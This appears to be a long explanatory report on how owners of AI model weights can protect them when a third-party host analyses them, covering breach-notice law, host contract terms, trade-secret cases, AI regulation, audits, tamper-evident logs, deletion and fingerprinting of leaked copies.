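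Suppose the host discovers on Monday at 9 a.m. that an intruder has copied the hospital's files. Article 33 requires the host to tell the hospital "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours, so the contract should set one. With a 24-hour limit, the hospital hears by Tuesday at 9 a.m. It then has 72 hours, until Friday at 9 a.m., to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Weekends count, and the hospital can send missing details later. If the risk to patients is high, Article 34 requires the hospital to tell them too.

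If the intruder took only encrypted files and the key is safe, the hospital probably does not have to tell patients. If the intruder took readable weights but no prompts, the hospital's duties depend on what the model memorised. The current three-day deadline is too short to study that from scratch, which is another reason to test the model before uploading it. The Council's text would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notice to the regulator only when a high risk to people is likely.

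American health-privacy law depends more on who holds the data. The main federal law, HIPAA, covers health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, so a start-up that collects health data directly from its users may fall outside it. A hospital would sign a "business associate agreement" with the host, similar to the GDPR's processor contract. The host must then report a breach to the hospital without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering it, so an American hospital has even more reason to set a short deadline by contract. Unlike the GDPR, HIPAA lists identifiers to remove, which makes its rules simpler to get out of. Records generally stop being protected if the hospital removes all 18 kinds of identifier on the list and does not know of any way to identify patients from what remains.

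## What contracts, trade-secret law and AI law require of the host

Privacy law protects the people in a model's training data, so it does not cover weights that contain no personal data. The owner of such a model depends mainly on its contract with the host, but hosts write their standard contracts to protect themselves.

### What Goodfire promises its customers

Goodfire's *Master Services Agreement* lets Goodfire show a customer's confidential information only to employees who need it for the work. When the agreement ends, Goodfire must promptly return every copy, or destroy them all and certify this in writing. It may not use the customer's data to train foundation models or other general models. Confidentiality lasts five years, and longer for anything that still counts as a trade secret. Because the disclosure clause mentions only employees, a customer should ask which contractors and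 cloud companies will also handle the weights.

The agreement offers much less on security. It has no security addendum or data-processing addendum, so a European hospital would need a further contract to satisfy the GDPR. It names no security controls, sets no deadline for reporting a breach and gives the customer no right to audit. Goodfire also disclaims any warranty that the service will be secure. In its blog post *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance*, Goodfire pledges to maintain the highest security standards, but a customer would struggle to enforce that pledge because the agreement replaces all earlier promises made outside it.

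If someone steals the weights, Goodfire's agreement excludes liability for a "breach of data or system security", lost profits and lost value. It also caps Goodfire's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. It makes no exception for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, although a court might refuse to apply the cap to deliberate wrongdoing. The customer can seek an injunction without posting a bond, which might stop Goodfire from disclosing the weights but would not recover them from a thief.

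An order form can change any of these terms, because it overrides the agreement on the matters it covers. Large customers may well have negotiated better terms.

### Who may use the results

Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* apply when an order form refers to them. They list model weights among the "customer materials", which Goodfire may use only to provide the platform. Prompts, agent actions, intermediate outputs, analyses and reports are classed as "workflow data". The customer owns this data but gives Goodfire a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use it for training and improving the platform, as long as Goodfire does not reveal the customer's identity or confidential information.

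The boundary between the two categories is unclear for some important outputs. Customer materials are things the customer uploads or connects, but the platform produces edited models and recorded activations, so Goodfire could argue that both are workflow data. The proviso about confidential information would still give these outputs some protection. An owner can avoid the argument by having the order form list edited weights, activations, probes and reports as customer materials. The order form should also settle how a perpetual licence fits with the duty to destroy confidential information when the agreement ends. If the workflow data includes patients' details, reusing it for training could also make Goodfire a controller under the GDPR.

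### What a liability cap covers

If an owner pays a host $500,000 a year and loses a model worth $20 million, a cap of twelve months' fees covers at most 2.5 per cent of the loss, and an exclusion for security breaches may remove even that. A customer with a single $1,000-a-month seat could recover at most $12,000, or $1,000 if the breach came after only one monthly payment.

A cap also gives the host less reason to spend on security. If the yearly chance of theft is 5 per cent, the owner loses an average of $1 million a year, while the host's capped liability averages $25,000. A measure that halves the risk is worth $500,000 a year to the owner but saves the host only $12,500. If the same measure protects fifty such customers from a breach that would expose them all, it saves the host $625,000, so the host would have reason to spend $200,000 on it even with the cap. If the contract excludes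 liability completely, the measure saves the host nothing in liability, and the host has only its reputation to protect. A specialist that depends on owners' trust may care a lot about its reputation, but the owner cannot enforce that.

### Terms at three other AI companies

The terms of Together AI, which runs and trains models for customers, date from May 2026. HiddenLayer, a security company that scans customers' models, has *Master Terms* (2026) and *Product Specific Terms* (2026), the latter of which confirm that customers submit weights for inspection. Mindgard's *Master Services Agreement* (2026) covers simulated attacks on AI systems. Goodfire's *Pilot Agreement*, for customers trying out its software, differs from its master agreement in important ways.

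| Terms | Confidentiality | Security promise | Limit on liability | Exceptions to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, master agreement | Covers unmarked information too | None | Twelve months' fees; breaches excluded | None stated |
| Goodfire, pilot | Only information marked or identified as confidential | None | The pilot fee; breaches excluded | None stated |
| Together AI | None unless agreed in writing | A programme that meets industry standards | Twelve months' fees | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, misappropriation of intellectual property |
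| HiddenLayer | At least reasonable care | Separate terms for personal data | Twelve months' fees | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct |
| Mindgard | Reasonable precautions | At least industry-standard procedures | Twelve months' fees | Certain claims by third parties |

Hosts usually cap their liability at twelve months' fees, so an owner will not avoid the cap by changing hosts. The exceptions to the cap vary more. An exception for gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, is hard to use because the owner would have to prove it with evidence that is mostly in the host's possession. A promise to meet "industry standards" is also hard to enforce, since the two sides could argue for months about what the standard was.

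Together AI promises to protect customers' content, but it defines that content as text, images and prompts, so it is doubtful whether the promise covers an uploaded model. It also forbids customers from sending any medical information, which would rule out the hospital's test prompts. HiddenLayer may keep copies on its backup servers after the agreement ends. Mindgard owns the results of its tests, and customers generally need its consent to share them. A start-up that wants to show the report to an investor should agree on this with Mindgard before paying for the test.

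Trials have the weakest terms. HiddenLayer caps its liability for a free trial at $100 and Mindgard caps its at $500, while Silico pilots include no security commitments unless the order form adds some. Theft during a trial exposes the same weights as theft during a paid project, so an owner should test a host with a public model.

An owner should also consider who might buy the host. All four companies' terms allow the host to transfer the contract to a buyer, or at least do not prevent it. OpenAI once discussed buying Goodfire. If the sale had gone ahead, OpenAI might have obtained the weights of Goodfire customers that compete with it, without any breach of contract.

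### How a careless upload can weaken a trade secret

Copyright may not protect weights, because a training program produces them rather than a person. Trade-secret law suits them better. In the United States, information qualifies as a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* argues that frontier models' weights easily meet this test. The firm represents clients in trade-secret disputes, but the argument is strong for any valuable model whose weights the owner has kept private.

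The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets much the same test. The information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. National laws put the directive into effect, so the details differ between member states.

Companies often share trade secrets under confidentiality agreements, and they can give weights to a host in the same way without making them public. Uploading weights to a host that has no duty to keep them confidential can jeopardize their trade-secret protection. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes a January 2026 case in which a woman said that OpenAI had taken "frameworks" she developed while using its public AI tool. A federal judge in California dismissed her claim because she had voluntarily shared her ideas with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential, which was inconsistent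 with taking reasonable measures to protect them. OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of the tool's outputs, but the judge held that owning them did not make them secret.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and it did not address business services with negotiated confidentiality terms. But an owner who uploaded weights under Together AI's standard terms, with no separate confidentiality agreement, would have to explain why its case was different. The owner could point to the company's security programme and the limits on its use of customers' content, but a signed confidentiality agreement would be much better evidence.

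If a customer on Goodfire's pilot terms uploads weights without marking or identifying them as confidential, the contract may not protect them, and a defendant in a later trade-secret suit could cite the omission as proof of carelessness. A sentence in the order form identifying the weights as confidential prevents this.

Courts do not require perfect security. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes an appeal over software code whose owner had required employees to sign confidentiality agreements. The court held that this was enough for the case to proceed, because what is reasonable depends on the secret and its context. By the same reasoning, the owner of a $20 million model might have to show more than signed agreements. In *Trade Secrets 2026*, Gershenson and Pope (2026) describe a possible arms race in which owners must keep improving their protection, and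 they worry that some would spend too much on it.

### What recent cases mean for stolen weights

The best-known recent AI cases concern parts of a system other than the weights. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed xAI's claim in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take secrets. The dispute concerned source code and internal material. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) describes a suit by OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, over the hidden instructions that guide its model. The suit ended soon after it was filed and did not settle what the law protects.

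Trade-secret claims tend to fail when they describe the secret vaguely. According to EACCNY, a European-American chamber of commerce, a court found that xAI had not identified any dataset or method of preparing data that was distinctive enough to be a trade secret. Weights are easier to identify because the hash that the owner signs before an upload specifies one exact file. The host's copy of that hash shows who received the file.

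An owner must also prove that the defendant took the secret. National Law Review's *Texas Court of Appeals Affirms Business Court’s Denial of Trade Secret Injunction* covers a dispute between two developers of self-driving lorries. CreateAI suspected Bot Auto, its former chief executive's new company, of taking its secrets, partly because Bot Auto had progressed quickly. The court held that suspicion and a rival's rapid success did not justify an injunction. CreateAI had also shown the positions of its sensors in a presentation to investors, so those were no longer secret.

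Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that it may be impossible to tell whether stolen code contributed to a rival's model without deep access to the rival's systems. A copied weight file leaves better evidence. If a court orders the rival to produce its weights, an expert can compare the two sets directly, and light retraining would change most of the weights only slightly. To get that order, the owner needs enough evidence to persuade the court, and the host's access logs may be the only source.

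Trade-secret law works best against the thief and anyone who uses the weights when they knew or should have known they were stolen. It gives the owner little recourse against a host that was merely careless, because a host that suffers a break-in has normally not taken, used or disclosed the secret itself. The owner therefore has to sue for breach of contract or negligence, and the liability cap applies. For the same reason, Together AI's exception for misappropriation would probably not cover a theft by outsiders. If the thief publishes the weights, they may lose trade-secret protection altogether.

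### What AI law asks of developers

The main AI laws on the security of weights apply only to the largest models. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the laws of California and New York start at 10²⁶. By a common estimate, training takes six calculations per weight per token. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴. The 140-gigabyte model in the earlier examples would therefore fall below all three thresholds, although the European Commission can designate smaller models.

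Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. It is voluntary, but developers who do not sign have to show that they comply in some other way. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must decide which attackers they need to be able to stop, including insiders and criminals. They must keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and encrypt the weights in storage and in transit. They must send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such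 as the theft of its weights. Many models should also undergo independent outside evaluation, so developers have to give outsiders tightly controlled access.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main security duty applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework that includes their practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. The law sets no particular level of security. A developer that promised in its framework to keep weights on its own servers would therefore break the law by uploading them to a third-party platform, but it might not if its framework were vaguer. The theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury, and the developer then normally has 15 days to report it.

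New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident.

None of these laws directly regulates an analysis company that only holds someone else's model. The developer remains responsible, so it has to pass its duties on by contract. To keep a complete register of its weights, a signatory of the Code needs the host to report where it stores every copy, including backups. The signatory also needs the host to tell it about any theft so that it can report the theft itself. Goodfire's master agreement requires neither, so a frontier developer would need to add both requirements.

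Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to medical devices, the maker of the heart-ultrasound model will have to protect its product against poisoned models and attacks on confidentiality. If a host edits the weights, the maker will therefore have to check the new version for tampering before putting it into a scanner.

### Laws that bind the host itself

| Law | Who must comply | What it requires |
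|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret law | Anyone who receives the secret | No use or disclosure without permission |
| GDPR | Processors as well as controllers | Suitable security, if the weights or prompts contain personal data |
| The EU's NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and larger providers of cloud, managed and other listed services | Security measures; a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident |
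| American export rules | Anyone who exports controlled items | Licences where required; no dealings with certain people and countries |

NIS2 comes closest to a general security law for hosts. It covers companies outside the EU that offer the listed services in the EU, but exempts many with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover. An analysis start-up could therefore be exempt while holding models worth far more than its turnover. The directive's 24-hour incident warning goes to the authorities, so the model owner still needs a contract clause requiring the host to notify it.

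Data-breach laws usually protect personal data, so if a thief takes only weights that contain no personal data, the host may have no statutory duty to tell the weights' owner.

### American export controls on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule was the only US export control written specifically for weights. The department can introduce a new one with little warning, so the owner of a very large model should check the rules before each transfer abroad.

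The general export rules still restrict transfers to embargoed countries and listed companies, and transfers for some military and weapons uses. When technology needs a licence, showing it to a foreign employee inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Storing a file abroad under end-to-end encryption generally does not count as an export, but a host has to decrypt the weights to analyse them.

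Goodfire makes the customer responsible for complying with these rules and obtaining any licence. HiddenLayer requires both sides to comply, but makes the customer solely responsible for where the customer sends its content. Yet the host chooses its data centres and hires its engineers, and the owner may not know where they are. The contract should therefore list the countries where the host may store or view the weights.

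### Clauses an owner should ask for

The table gives starting points for a lawyer. "Protected material" includes everything the first clause lists.

| Subject | Draft wording | Why a host may resist |
|---|---|---|
| What the contract protects | "Protected material means the weights, every copy and edited version, and all activations, probes and reports made from them." | It wants to use what it learns to improve its tools. |
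| Named controls | "The host shall apply the controls in Schedule A and may replace one only with a control at least as strong." | Any small lapse becomes a breach of contract. |
| Notice of a breach | "The host shall telephone the owner within 12 hours of reasonably suspecting that an intruder has reached systems that hold protected material." | Many early suspicions prove false. |
| Subprocessors and subcontractors | "No new company may handle protected material until the owner approves it in writing." | One customer could block a change that affects all the others. |
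| Audits | "The owner may inspect the controls and logs for its account once a year and after any breach." | Fifty customers would mean almost one inspection a week. |
| Evidence | "The host shall keep access logs for three years and give the owner those that concern its model." | The owner may use the logs to sue it. |
| Sale of the host | "The owner may require deletion before a buyer gains access to protected material." | A buyer may pay less for a company whose customers can leave. |
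| Liability | "The host shall compensate the owner for theft or disclosure of protected material, up to $5 million. No exclusion reduces this amount." | One breach could bring a claim from every customer at once. |

Schedule A should contain controls that either side can check, such as an owner-held key, no standing staff access, a daily egress limit and a deletion date. Specific promises also make a breach easier to prove in court. The owner can show from the traffic log alone that the host exceeded a limit of one gigabyte a day, whereas proving a failure to meet "industry standards" requires expert witnesses.

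A 12-hour deadline for notice might have let Uber cut its connection to Fireworks before the theft. To limit false alarms, the host can insist that a suspicion requires notice only if it concerns systems that hold the customer's files. The host can also insist that its first notice may be incomplete.

The host and its customers can also compromise fairly easily on subprocessors and audits. The host can give 30 days' notice of a new subprocessor and let any customer who objects leave with a refund and have its files deleted. It can share one independent audit report with all its customers and allow individual inspections only after a breach. Keeping logs for three years matches the time limit for a federal trade-secret claim in the United States, which runs from when the owner discovered the theft or should have discovered it.

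A higher liability cap is the hardest clause to win. If a host gave fifty customers a $5 million cap each, a single breach could cost it $250 million. Most young companies could not pay that, and an owner would recover very little from a bankrupt host. Insurance pays only up to the policy's limit. A $10 million policy split equally among fifty customers would pay each $200,000, or 1 per cent of the value of a $20 million model. An owner should therefore ask to see the policy, find out how many customers share it, and consider insuring the model itself.

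An owner who pays $1,000 a month has little chance of negotiating most of these clauses, but can still ask for controls that cost the host almost nothing, such as an early deletion date and a key that the owner can revoke. The owner can revoke the key on the day of a breach, without first winning a lawsuit.

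## What audits, logs and deletion certificates can prove

A contract can require a host to restrict access to the weights and delete them on time. The owner cannot watch the host do this, so it has to rely on evidence such as an auditor's report, access logs and a deletion certificate.

### What a SOC 2 Type II report tests

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, which are the safeguards the company has set for itself. The host describes its system and lists its controls, and the auditor judges them against criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, a report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Many cover only security. An owner should ask for a report that also covers confidentiality, because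 those criteria include the disposal of confidential material.

A Type I report assesses whether the controls were well designed as of a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, which can be short. QuesTek Innovations (2025), a materials-engineering company, published a Type II report covering three months.

A host may require a second person to approve every request for access to weights. To test this control, the auditor picks some requests from a list for the period and looks for the approvals. Auditors cannot always test every case, as the audit firm Linford & Co explains. If 8 of 400 requests had no approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all eight about 59 per cent of the time, though a thief may need only one of them. The auditor would have to check about 125 requests for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one without approval.

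Goodfire's auditor found no exceptions (tested cases in which a control failed) in 2026. This is good evidence that the young company follows its own rules consistently, but it doesn't show what those rules are. Goodfire publishes a summary, the SOC 3 report, and provides the full report on request. An owner should request the full report, because the SOC 3 report leaves out the individual tests and their results.

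The full report matters because a weak control can pass an audit. If a host promises to scan every uploaded model file for malware, and the scanner ran on every upload in the sample, the auditor has no exception to report, even if the scanner misses malware. In Pradhan and colleagues' test, PickleScan ran on all 3,000 malicious files and flagged none. A host can also meet the SOC 2 security criteria with controls that would not stop a leading state's spies, and a SOC 2 report does not give an SL rating. An owner who fears hostile files or state attackers should look for controls against those threats, such as converting pickle files on a machine with no network connection.

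### What falls outside the audited system

METR, one of the evaluators OpenAI has engaged, has published its auditor's full report. The *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the design of METR's security controls as of 1 August 2025, and the auditor signed it four and a half months later. The audited system includes METR's evaluation servers and data stores but excludes developers' sandboxes. METR uses Amazon's cloud, but the auditor did not examine Amazon and assumed that Amazon's controls worked.

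METR (2026) later disclosed two security incidents. In one, in March 2026, an attacker found an application that a researcher had put on a personal cloud machine, where a flaw had disabled the login page. The attacker took a key for publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The auditor's examination would not have covered a personal machine.

In May an outside researcher reported a bug in METR's public transcript viewer that gave access to unpublished results. Some of these results came from sensitive models and were in the exposed database by mistake. METR believes no attacker reached sensitive information in this incident.

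The equivalent of the March incident at an analysis host would be a model file on somebody's test machine. The owner of the weights should check that the audit covered every system that can hold them, including development machines, which gave intruders a way into Fireworks.

### Doubts about the auditors

In 2026 a group of anonymous former customers accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for audits, of fabricating reports. They said that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Delve denies the accusations. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports Delve's response that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the evidence it was accused of pre-filling consisted of standard templates.

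The AICPA has since told the accountants who review audit firms' work to look for this problem. Under its guidance, an audit firm breaches professional standards if it uses the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for every client, ignoring each one's particular risks. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that a reviewer who suspects this may compare several of the firm's audits, often about five.

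A model owner can ask which firm performed the audit and how that firm did in its own last review. It can also check whether the tests suit a company that opens model files from strangers. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, similarly suggests asking whether the controls reflect the industry's risks.

### ISO certificates, penetration tests and NIST's drafts

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, including how a company identifies risks, chooses controls and checks that they work. The current edition lists 93 controls, according to ISO. According to NSF's *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System*, a certificate lasts three years, with an audit every year.

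Each certificate has a defined scope. EY CertifyPoint's (2024) certificate for Google's Firebase, a platform for building applications, lists the products, data centres and offices it covers. EY CertifyPoint adds that its assessors worked from samples and that the certificate gives no assurance about Google's performance. A host's certificate should name the analysis platform, and the owner should ask for the "Statement of Applicability" to see which of the 93 controls the host has adopted.

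According to IEC (2023), ISO 42001 applies the same approach to developing and using AI responsibly, including ethics and transparency. A host could manage these well and still protect its customers' weights poorly.

Fireworks' *Data Security* lists both ISO certificates, another for privacy, a SOC 2 Type II report and regular penetration tests. Intruders still reached its customers' data in October 2026, so an owner should not treat certificates as proof that its weights are safe. This one case does not make certificates worthless, since companies without them may have more breaches.

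A penetration test gives an owner more direct evidence of a host's security, because testers try to break in. The result depends on their skill, how long they had and what they were allowed to attack. If three people fail to break in over two weeks, the host can probably stop a similar group of criminals, but a state agency could spend a year on the same attack.

An analysis host should have its testers start from an ordinary customer account, upload a malicious model file and try to steal a dummy tenant's weights. The owner of the weights should ask for the findings and ask whether the testers tested again after the repairs. Software updates can introduce new flaws, so a test from last year is weak evidence about the current platform.

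No government standard yet fills these gaps. NIST plans to adapt its catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems to cover AI, including the protection of model weights. The project is now called NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because a September 2026 executive order required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Its five planned guides cover language models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. None is specifically for a company that analyses other companies' models, although the predictive-model guide may help the maker of a heart-ultrasound model.

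NIST aimed to publish the first full draft of its new controls early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In October 2026 the project's page still listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline, so an auditor cannot yet test a host against the controls.

### What a useful access log records

An auditor usually checks a sample of past events, while a log can cover all of them. METR's system logs record the source and destination addresses, the username and the time, according to its SOC 2 report. These fields show who connected to which machine. An owner of weights also needs to know which file the user opened, why, and how much data left the machine.

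| What the log records | Example | What the owner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file | The hash the owner signed before the upload | Which version of the model somebody opened |
| Person or service | Analyst 14 | Whether that account should have access |
| Job | Train a probe on layer 20 | Whether the work was part of the project |
| Approval | Owner's engineer, 09:12 | Whether approval came before access |
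| Time | 09:15 to 11:40 | Whether access continued after the job ended |
| Bytes sent out | 3.2 megabytes | Whether the total stays under the egress limit |

The owner should compare the host's log with records the host does not control. If the owner's key service released the key 21 times and the host's log shows only 20 jobs, the log is missing one use of the weights. The equipment that enforces the egress limit should keep its own count of outgoing bytes, so that an intruder on the analysis machines cannot change both records.

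Someone also has to read the log. METR's staff took weeks to notice the stolen key, partly because they were used to heavy traffic and frequent errors from their own tests. Automatic alerts help if the host sets them for each job, since 100 gigabytes of traffic may be normal for one job and alarming for another.

NIST is considering new guidance on logs for AI systems, including records of where a model came from and what happened to it, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

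### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

An intruder who controls the host's systems can edit the log to hide a theft, and so can a dishonest employee. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The host calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, but a toy version is easier to follow. In this example, each entry is the number of gigabytes sent out, and h(0) is 0. The toy function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds 13 times the new entry, and returns the remainder after dividing by 97.

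Suppose a thief sends out 35 gigabytes, which the log records as entry 2. The thief later changes that entry to 1.

| Entry | Original gigabytes | Original hash | Gigabytes after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 35 | 61 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 65 | 2 | 75 |

If the thief changes only the number of gigabytes, anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 7 instead of the stored 61. A more careful thief also replaces the second and third hashes, which makes the log consistent again but changes its last hash from 65 to 75. An owner who received the original last hash can tell that somebody has rewritten the log.

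The latest hash therefore has to be stored outside the host. If the host has the only copy, the thief can replace it too. The host should send the latest hash to the owner automatically, perhaps every ten minutes. A thief could then rewrite only the entries added since the last hash was sent.

The toy function has only 97 possible results, so a thief could easily find a false entry that gives the same hash. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, so finding one is infeasible. Even so, the chain protects only what the host wrote down, so it cannot reveal an event that nobody logged or an entry that was false from the start.

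### Deletion and the copies that remain

If the owner destroys its tenant key, the host's encrypted copies become unreadable, unless someone used a running job to save the data key that decrypts the file itself.

Several kinds of readable copy may also remain:

- **Backups.** A saved image of a running machine can include the decrypted weights in its memory.
- **Converted files.** The host may have made a safetensors version of a pickle file, or a smaller four-bit version for quick tests.
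- **Caches.** Analysis machines often keep recently used models on a local disk so that the next job starts faster.
- **Crash files.** When a program fails, the system may save the contents of its memory for engineers to study.
- **Results.** Edited models contain most of the original weights, and stored activations can reveal the test data.

The host can search its storage for the model's hash, but that finds only exact copies. A converted file has a different hash even though it contains the same weights, so the host should also search for large files and keep a list of every copy its software creates.

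*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the current American guidance on erasing data. NIST's July 2025 draft defines sanitisation as making data infeasible to access "for a given level of effort". A method that stops ordinary recovery software may therefore not stop a specialist laboratory, so the owner and the host should agree in advance which kind of attacker the erasure has to stop.

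The new edition replaces one from 2014. According to NIST, it moves away from instructions for individual devices and towards an organisation-wide programme, and it addresses how to establish trust in a manufacturer's built-in erasure methods. NIST says the draft added "logical sanitization" to account for cloud storage. This matters to a host that rents its storage, because it can delete files and keys but cannot shred a cloud provider's disks. METR, for example, leaves the destruction of its production hardware to Amazon, and METR's auditor did not examine that work.

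METR's controls also require a certificate for each destroyed device. Such a certificate can be strong evidence because it covers one identifiable object that a witness can watch being shredded. A certificate that a host has deleted "all copies" of a model is much weaker. It records the host's promise that it deleted the copies it knew about, but cannot show that no other copy exists. The "auditable confirmation" of deletion that Fireworks offers its customers has the same limit.

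A deletion certificate is still worth having, because a host that signs a false one is easier to sue. It should list every place the host searched, the method it used, who did the work and when the last backup will expire. Before uploading anything valuable, an owner can also test the deletion process by uploading a worthless model, asking the host to delete it, and then asking the host's engineers to try to recover it from backups and caches.

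### Tracing a leaked copy by its fingerprint

To help trace a stolen model to the recipient whose copy it was, the owner can give each recipient a version with a different fingerprint. A fingerprint is a slight change to the weights that has little effect on normal use but that the owner can detect with a secret test.

*ForgetMark* (2026) describes a method that makes a model forget its usual answers to 100 chosen prompts. To check whether a suspect model is a copy, the owner gives it the same prompts. A prompt counts as a match if the model assigns the old answer a probability below 0.1 per cent. If the owner can see only the model's text output, a prompt counts as a match when the output has almost nothing in common with the old answer. An unrelated model that words its answers differently might also produce matches, so the owner should also run the test on models that cannot be copies.

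*EverTracer* (2025) uses ordinary text to identify copied models. The owner fine-tunes the model on one part of a collection and a reference model on another part. If a suspect model assigns unusually high probabilities to the text in the first part, compared with the reference model, it is probably a copy. The method is similar to the tests for whether a patient's record was in the training data. It requires the suspect model's probabilities for individual words, which a thief who offers only a chat service may not reveal.

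The evidence on whether fingerprints survive changes to a model is mixed. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that fine-tuning can weaken or erase a fingerprint even when the thief is not trying to remove it. Merging the stolen model with another can hide the fingerprint completely. Compression is also a risk, because it changes the weights.

*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports better results for fingerprints that another model generates from a text description. The fingerprints still worked after compression to lower precision and, in most of the models, after fine-tuning on general instructions and medical conversations, which is encouraging for a hospital. But these tests used ordinary fine-tuning, and a thief who knows about the fingerprint could combine several methods to remove it.

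A false match becomes more likely as the number of recipients grows. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly matching an unrelated model, and the owner runs fifty independent tests, one for each recipient's fingerprint, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. The owner therefore needs a much stricter threshold before it accuses anyone.

Fingerprints also complicate the analysis. A fingerprint triggered by secret prompts works much like a backdoor, so a host that scans for backdoors may find it. The owner then has to reveal the fingerprint or pay analysts to investigate it. The method in *EverTracer* avoids special trigger phrases, which should reduce this problem.

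A match shows which copy leaked but not who took it. The host's version could have leaked through an employee, an intruder or the host's cloud provider. The owner should also delete its own copy of that version after the upload, or the host can argue that the leak came from the owner.

### Matching the evidence to the question

An owner may want to know how the host behaved in the past, how secure it is now, or whether any copies of the model remain.

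| Question | Evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Past conduct | SOC 2 Type II report | The host's stated controls worked in the cases the auditor tested |
| Past conduct | ISO 27001 certificate | The host's security management met the standard when assessors last checked |
| Past conduct | Access log, with its latest hash held by the owner | Nobody has changed the recorded events since the owner received the hash |
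| Past conduct | Fingerprint | Which recipient's copy a leaked model probably came from |
| Present state | Recent penetration test | What one team could break into at the time |
| Present state | Attestation | Which code an enclave is running |
| Absence of copies | Destruction of the owner's key | Copies that depend on that key are unreadable, unless somebody saved the data key |
| Absence of copies | Deletion certificate | The host has promised that it deleted the copies it knew about |

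An independent count of outgoing bytes can rule out some copying of model weights to places outside the host. If only 6 gigabytes left over the network during a project, nobody could have sent a complete 140-gigabyte model that way without compressing it more than twentyfold.
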